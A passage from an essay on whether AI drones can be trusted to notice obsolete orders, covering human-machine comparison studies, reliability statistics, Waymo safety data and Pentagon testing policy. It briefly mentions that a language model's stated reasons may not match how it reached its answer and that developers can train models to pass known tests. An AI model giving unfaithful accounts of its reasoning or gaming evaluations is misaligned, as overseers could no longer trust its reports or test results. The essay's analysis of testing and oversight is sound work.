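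Klein and colleagues describe a case from the 1991 Gulf War. The commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet anti-ship missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, but then realised that none of the other ships nearby was reporting a missile, though all of them should have detected it. He concluded that the report was probably false, as it turned out to be, and turned his main attention to other matters while keeping his defences ready.

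Both men noticed that something was missing, as a pilot would have to at the quiet bridge. They could because Petrov knew what a nuclear attack should look like, and the cruiser's commander knew what his neighbours' radars could detect.

Jamming removes some of this evidence. If the enemy had been blocking the fleet's radios, the other ships' silence would have meant nothing, and the commander would have had no good reason to doubt the report. So human judgment also gets worse when communications fail, though probably less than the judgment of a machine that has only its camera and its orders. A general-purpose model might know from its training data that five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war. But it would still have to apply that knowledge without being prompted, which agents often failed to do in tests of silent changes.

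### Three advantages that people may have

Even if people and machines missed obsolete orders equally often, a commander might still prefer people. The first reason is that people make different mistakes. In the exercise by Shattuck and Woods, the company commanders failed on the strictest measure in 21 of 32 episodes, or about 66 per cent. If four officers faced the same surprise and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would understand it is:

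1 − 0.66⁴ = 0.81, or 81 per cent

Four identical copies of one program, with the same failure rate and the same information, would have only a 34 per cent chance that at least one notices the plan no longer fits. Real officers share training and doctrine, so their failures would overlap, and their chance would be lower than the 81 per cent calculated for four independent officers. But even partial independence gives useful protection against common-mode failure.

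The second is that people can voice their doubts, so one person who notices can rescue the rest. The record is mixed. As Flight 1420 came in to land, the first officer thought about telling the captain to abandon the approach. If he spoke, it was too quietly for anyone to hear. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet approached Burbank, California, far too high and too fast. The first officer saw that it was outside the limits for a safe approach, but said nothing because the captain was already doing everything possible to correct it. The jet touched down more than 40 knots above its target speed, broke through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station.

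Berman and Dismukes recommend that crews ask early, "What if our assumptions are wrong? How will we know?" Engineers could build the same questions into a machine's instructions. But a reminder to check barely helped the model in the clinic experiment by Kadu and colleagues, and Berman and Dismukes give no figures for how well the questions work with pilots. Jamming also limits this advantage, because a pilot alone in a cockpit then has nobody to tell.

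Investigators can also question people afterwards. Shattuck and Woods needed the officers' spoken reasoning to discover that three of the matching responses were coincidences. After the Burbank accident, the captain told investigators that he had no idea the jet was going so fast, which showed that he had lost track of the speed rather than knowingly accepted the risk. However, memories are unreliable, and people under investigation have reasons not to be fully truthful.

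A machine can keep an exact record of what its sensors received and what it did, and engineers can rerun the same software with one detail changed, which they can't do with a pilot. This makes it easier to find out whether a machine would repeat a mistake, provided that investigators recover the machine. Neither has a clear advantage when investigators are looking for the cause of a single mistake, because a complete log may not show why a learned model made a choice, and a language model's written account of its reasons may not match the process that produced its answer.

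### Putting people and machines through the same surprise

Heller is right that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier. The premise that people usually notice when a plan no longer fits is too strong as a general rule. In the one direct test of commander's intent, only about a third of the responses succeeded on the strictest measure, and trained observers in other fields regularly miss large and obvious things.

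That weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that a drone would do as well as the soldier it replaced. To show that, a defender of machines needs to know how often each fails in the same situation. The officers' 34 per cent shouldn't be compared with the scores of agents that booked clinic appointments or approved insurance claims, because the tasks have too little in common.

An old comparison of people with machines favours people. Shattuck and Woods cite a 1987 field study by Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods, in which technicians solved problems with the help of an expert system. In 78 per cent of cases, the correct solution departed from the predetermined plan, and the technicians had to supply knowledge the program lacked and act outside its directions. The study is good evidence about rule-based programs of the 1980s but weak evidence about current models.

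Newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 and *Humanity's First Exam* have given people and current models the same puzzles, but neither included an order that had lost its purpose. No published study seems to have given soldiers and machines the same order, changed the situation without telling them, and counted how many of each noticed.

The exercise by Shattuck and Woods would be a good starting point. Researchers could give the same orders and surprises to company commanders and to a model small enough to fit on a drone. Experienced officers could then judge the written responses without knowing who or what had produced them. Using several judges for each response would reduce the dependence on one battalion commander's opinion.

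A fair test would need to include some orders that were still sound. Otherwise, a machine or an overcautious officer could get a perfect score for noticing by abandoning every mission. The human and the machine would also need the same information. If a soldier had a full view of the near bank and a drone had only a picture of the bridge, the test would measure their sensors as much as their judgment, although a commander choosing between them would care about both.

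The people should be as tired and busy as they would be in the field, and the machine should receive blurred pictures and broken messages instead of neat written reports. Some changes should be unannounced, because noticing a surprise is harder than responding well to a report of one.

No study design could make the two groups fully comparable. As Hults and colleagues point out, a person who has met one surprise starts to look for others, so researchers can observe each officer's unsuspecting response only once. They would need hundreds of officers to measure a rare failure. Researchers can reset a model and show it the same surprise as often as they like, but developers who have seen the test can train the next version to pass it.

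## What testing can and cannot show about rare and new conditions

Suppose a drone completes 100 trial missions without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, so it might fail about 30 times in 1,000 missions. To show that failures are much rarer, the army needs many more trials, and they have to resemble the war in which it will use the drone. Even if the army pays for more trials, it can't run them under the actual conditions of a war that hasn't started.

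### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 successes in a row. If the drone fails once, the number of trials required rises to about 47,000.

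| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed, with no failures | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 411,000 years |

Each trial counts in full only if it is independent of the others. If eight drones with the same software attack one bridge on one afternoon, the same smoke or software flaw can affect them all, so the exercise provides as much evidence as somewhere between one and eight independent trials.

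The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. The usual target for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces also need sophisticated technology to survive the enemy. A drone that replaces a tired crew might be worth having even if it failed once in 1,000 missions.

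### Aircraft software and cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system against the strictest reliability requirements. If a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

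Fixing each fault as it is found and projecting the improvement forwards can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli made such a projection from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as its programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

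Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults are rarer, so each repair improves reliability less. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In a study of some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

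*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same rule to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

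These results are less discouraging for drones than they look. Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it met even the strictest standard. A drone also makes few decisions to strike on each flight. At a tenth of a second each, a simulator could run 30,000 of them in 50 minutes, although somebody would have to establish the right answer to each one. Running enough trials is manageable at the failure rates an army might accept, but making them resemble the war is much harder.

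### When the war differs from the tests

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials come from the same mix of situations as the missions. Suppose a drone fails 0.01 per cent of the time in the conditions that its testers used and 50 per cent of the time in new ones. If 2 per cent of the situations it meets in war are new, its overall failure rate is:

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0101, or about 1 per cent

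That is a hundred times the tested figure, and the result depends almost entirely on the share of new situations.

| Share of situations that are new | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 5.01% |
| 30% | 15.01% |

Even if engineers made the drone perfect in the tested conditions, its overall failure rate would fall only from 1.01 to 1.00 per cent. To get the overall rate down to 0.1 per cent, they would have to cut the failure rate in new conditions from 50 to about 4.5 per cent.

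Littlewood and Strigini warned that testers could not use a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure what makes an environment hard for software. Project Maven was less accurate in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, which suggests that the problem is still serious.

In peacetime, the share of new situations depends on conditions such as weather and terrain, which an army can study. In war, the enemy can deliberately raise that share, for instance by covering every truck, which moves the drone down the table. The 2 per cent is therefore a guess about how inventive and well informed the enemy will be, which no test of the drone can measure.

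The army will respond by retraining the software, which produces a different program from the one it tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair. An army that updates its software every 90 days, as Maven's users did, would need about 333 successful trials a day to reach 30,000 before the next version.

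The old results keep some value after an update, because testers can rerun the earlier cases on the new version and catch many of the new mistakes. But retraining can change every number in a neural network, so engineers can't easily argue that the update affected only one kind of truck. An army can get stronger evidence about each version by updating less often, but this gives the enemy longer to exploit what it has learned.

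### Simulation and the search for failures

Defenders of testing reply that a good programme does much more than count successful flights. In a simulator, engineers can create snow, smoke, damaged sensors and friendly troops in captured trucks without endangering anyone, and can repeat a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes.

However, a simulator contains only what its designers put in. Most of the self-driving crashes that Cummings sorted were of kinds the cars' developers had not anticipated, so they would probably have left them out of a simulation too. She warns that armed forces that rely on simulation alone could miss catastrophic faults in AI weapons, and she wants governments to pay for physical test ranges. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, likewise says that digital models "must be coupled with live data collection". Live flights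 can expose errors in the simulator. Once corrected, the simulator can cover far more cases than the range, but neither will include a trick that only the enemy has thought of.

Live trials should be easier to arrange for drones than for crewed aircraft, because drone failures put fewer lives at risk. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed systems.

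Testers can also look for failures deliberately. In fuzz testing they feed the software random and unexpected inputs, and in combinatorial testing they try different conditions together. If ten conditions, such as light, weather and type of vehicle, can each take four values, there are more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of values. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, can try to fool the system, as the Marines did when they walked up to DARPA's detector under a cardboard box.

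Such searches find faults much faster than random trials, but they don't produce a failure rate. If a red team finds nothing in a month, the drone may be very good or the team may lack imagination, and the army can't use the 3/n rule to determine which.

A better design keeps whole conditions secret from the developers. Suppose testers invent 20 surprises, and the drone copes with all of them. The relevant *n* is then 20, however many flights they make under each surprise, so the drone could still fail in up to about 14 per cent of such conditions. If 2 per cent of wartime situations were new, failures at that rate would add less than 0.3 percentage points to its overall failure rate. This is useful evidence about how the drone handles novelty in general, if the testers' surprises are typical of the enemy's. Each surprise can be used only once, because developers will train the next version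 on it.

### Prior evidence and proof

People rarely judge a machine by its test record alone. They also know who built it, how simple it is and how similar machines have performed. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine that knowledge with the tests. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, after t₀ hours without a failure:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = ((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

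The numbers *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so after 1,000 clean hours the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 9,000, the observer's earlier knowledge counts as much as 9,000 clean hours, and the chance rises to 91 per cent.

Nearly all of that extra confidence comes from the prior belief, so someone has to justify that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that anyone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million without failing must more or less believe this already. There is little experience to support such a strong belief about a new kind of drone facing a new enemy.

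Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that such claims are rarely certain and that expert judgment will continue to matter. A small doubt can outweigh a strong claim. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a drone fails less than once in 10,000 missions. If the expert can't say anything about the other 1 per cent, the cautious assumption is that the drone would then always fail:

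0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101, or about 1 per cent

This is the same figure as in the example of changed conditions. In both cases, a small part of the calculation determines the answer, and nobody has good evidence about that part.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how the design of a system can make high confidence easier to reach. The method suits a complex controller with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. If the complex part fails once in 1,000 missions, and experts put the chance that the backup has any fault at 1 in 100, the chance that both let the army down is at most:

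1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Engineers can strengthen the case for a simple backup with a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its written specification. Littlewood and Strigini noted that proofs can contain mistakes and that they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Software that checks proofs has made mistakes much less likely since 1993, but the description can still be wrong. A proof that a drone never leaves a permitted area assumes that the drone's position readings are correct, and an enemy can falsify those readings by sending false satellite signals.

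Like runtime assurance, proof therefore works best for limits that a computer can measure, not for whether an attack still serves its purpose.

### Driverless cars as the best case

The remaining reply is that an army can start with easy missions, learn from them and expand gradually. Waymo has done this with its taxis one city at a time, first putting a specialist on board, then carrying only employees, then invited riders and finally the public.

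By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five parts of the United States. Its safety figures compare its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
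| Injury, vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These results are strong evidence that a machine can do a difficult job in public more safely than people do. The numbers come from Waymo, but the company must report its crashes to a federal regulator, publishes the data for others to check, and uses methods that have passed peer review. Cummings objects to such comparisons because remote staff help the cars. Waymo acknowledges this and treats the staff as part of the design, so its record is for cars that can call on people for help.

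Even this record can't answer Kalra and Paddock's question. At the national rate they used, about three deaths would occur in 271 million miles of human driving, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical finding on deaths alone.

The comparison also leaves out motorways, and the cities get little or no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also combines results from many software versions, which is reasonable if each version is about as good as the last, but the newest version has driven far fewer miles than the combined total. The delays during San Francisco's power cut happened despite Waymo's long record.

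| What Waymo has | What a military has |
|---|---|
| Streets that change little from month to month | An enemy who changes the conditions on purpose |
| Millions of miles a week in real use | Few real missions until a war begins |
| Crash rates for people on the same streets | No comparable error rate for soldiers |
| Cars that return with a record of each crash | Attack drones that often destroy themselves |
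| Remote staff who can answer questions | A link that the enemy can jam |
| Crashes that are easy to recognize | Strikes that may take months to investigate |

An army at war could overcome some of these disadvantages. Suppose it flies 1,000 drones a day under human control and installs the new software on them without letting it act. The software records what it would have attacked, and reviewers compare that with what the pilots did and what they learned later. In a month the army would have 30,000 trials against a real enemy in real weather. This would be much better evidence than a test range could give, although flights with a working link may differ from jammed ones, and the enemy can't react to software that isn't yet making decisions.

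### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American instructions for testing such systems in realistic conditions. Testers must keep an independent dataset that shares no examples with the training data and includes out-of-distribution samples, and they must withhold it from the developers. They must also examine whether users can predict what the system will do outside its expected range of performance. After the system enters service, testers must support monitoring that detects changes in its data and lets users return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

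These rules are sensible and address much of the criticism that armies test AI only on familiar pictures. But the independent data must come from existing scenarios, such as those defence planners use, so it includes only unexpected conditions that someone in the Pentagon has already imagined. The manual also lets the test agencies define how much testing is enough.

A larger gap is that the manual, as issued in December 2024, doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department planned to add them once test methods had matured. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained their wildfire coordinator by reinforcement learning, and language models are generative AI, so the manual leaves out the machines companies are most likely to offer for mission command. Two 2025 guidebooks, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems, cover the earlier testing done during development.

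DOT&E, which issued the manual, has since lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The office had 94 people before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth argued that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

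The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts to DOT&E in June 2026. A critical letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes the audit at length. The number of weapons programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173, and some staff had to cover kinds of warfare in which they lacked expertise. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track route for new weapons. The GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

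None of this proves that a particular AI weapon entered service without proper tests, and the armed services still have their own test agencies. The Pentagon also has a point about speed, since the enemy may learn to fool software before a slow test is finished. But the services want the weapons they are testing, so Congress set up an independent test office in 1983. In the defence act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its work.

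Outsiders now have less information about weapons testing. The office's annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, and Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has stopped publishing them. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI is also understaffed, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio's (2026) report on another GAO review.

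Reformers mostly want earlier and harsher tests. Daniels wants testers to try military AI in conditions it never saw in training, red teams to attack it, and troops' experience to reach its developers faster. ARI, a US policy organisation, asked Congress in April 2026 to require companies to demonstrate robustness before they win a contract, and to document their training data and known failures. A buyer could use that documentation to decide where not to send a drone. It would list only known failures, though, so the army would still need to test the drone with surprises the company hadn't seen.

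### How an army judges an officer

No army has shown statistically that a new lieutenant will recognize an obsolete order. If an officer completed 30 exercises without a serious misjudgment, that would show only that the officer's failure rate was probably below 10 per cent. Showing in the same way that it was probably below 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 exercises, or 82 years at one a day.

Armies rely on other evidence. Instructors watch cadets make decisions and ask them to explain their reasons. New officers start with small units, under superiors who can correct them, and receive larger commands as they gain experience. Officers also know they may have to answer for their decisions in court.

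Much of this works because people are alike. A new lieutenant has the same kind of mind as the many thousands who came before, so an army knows roughly what mistakes to expect, even if, as in Shattuck and Woods's exercise, they are common. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar argument for software. If all of a company's last *n* products met their requirements, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will is:

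(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes, the probability that the next product is good is 11/12, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that it is bad. Even that figure holds only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

The risk of common-mode failure gives an army reason to demand more evidence about a program than about an officer. But the results of testing one copy apply to every copy, so an army can justify testing a program far more thoroughly than it could test a person.

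It could also give the program something like an officer's career, starting with unarmed missions and adding responsibility as its record grows. But after every major update, it would have to decide how much of that record still applied to the new version.
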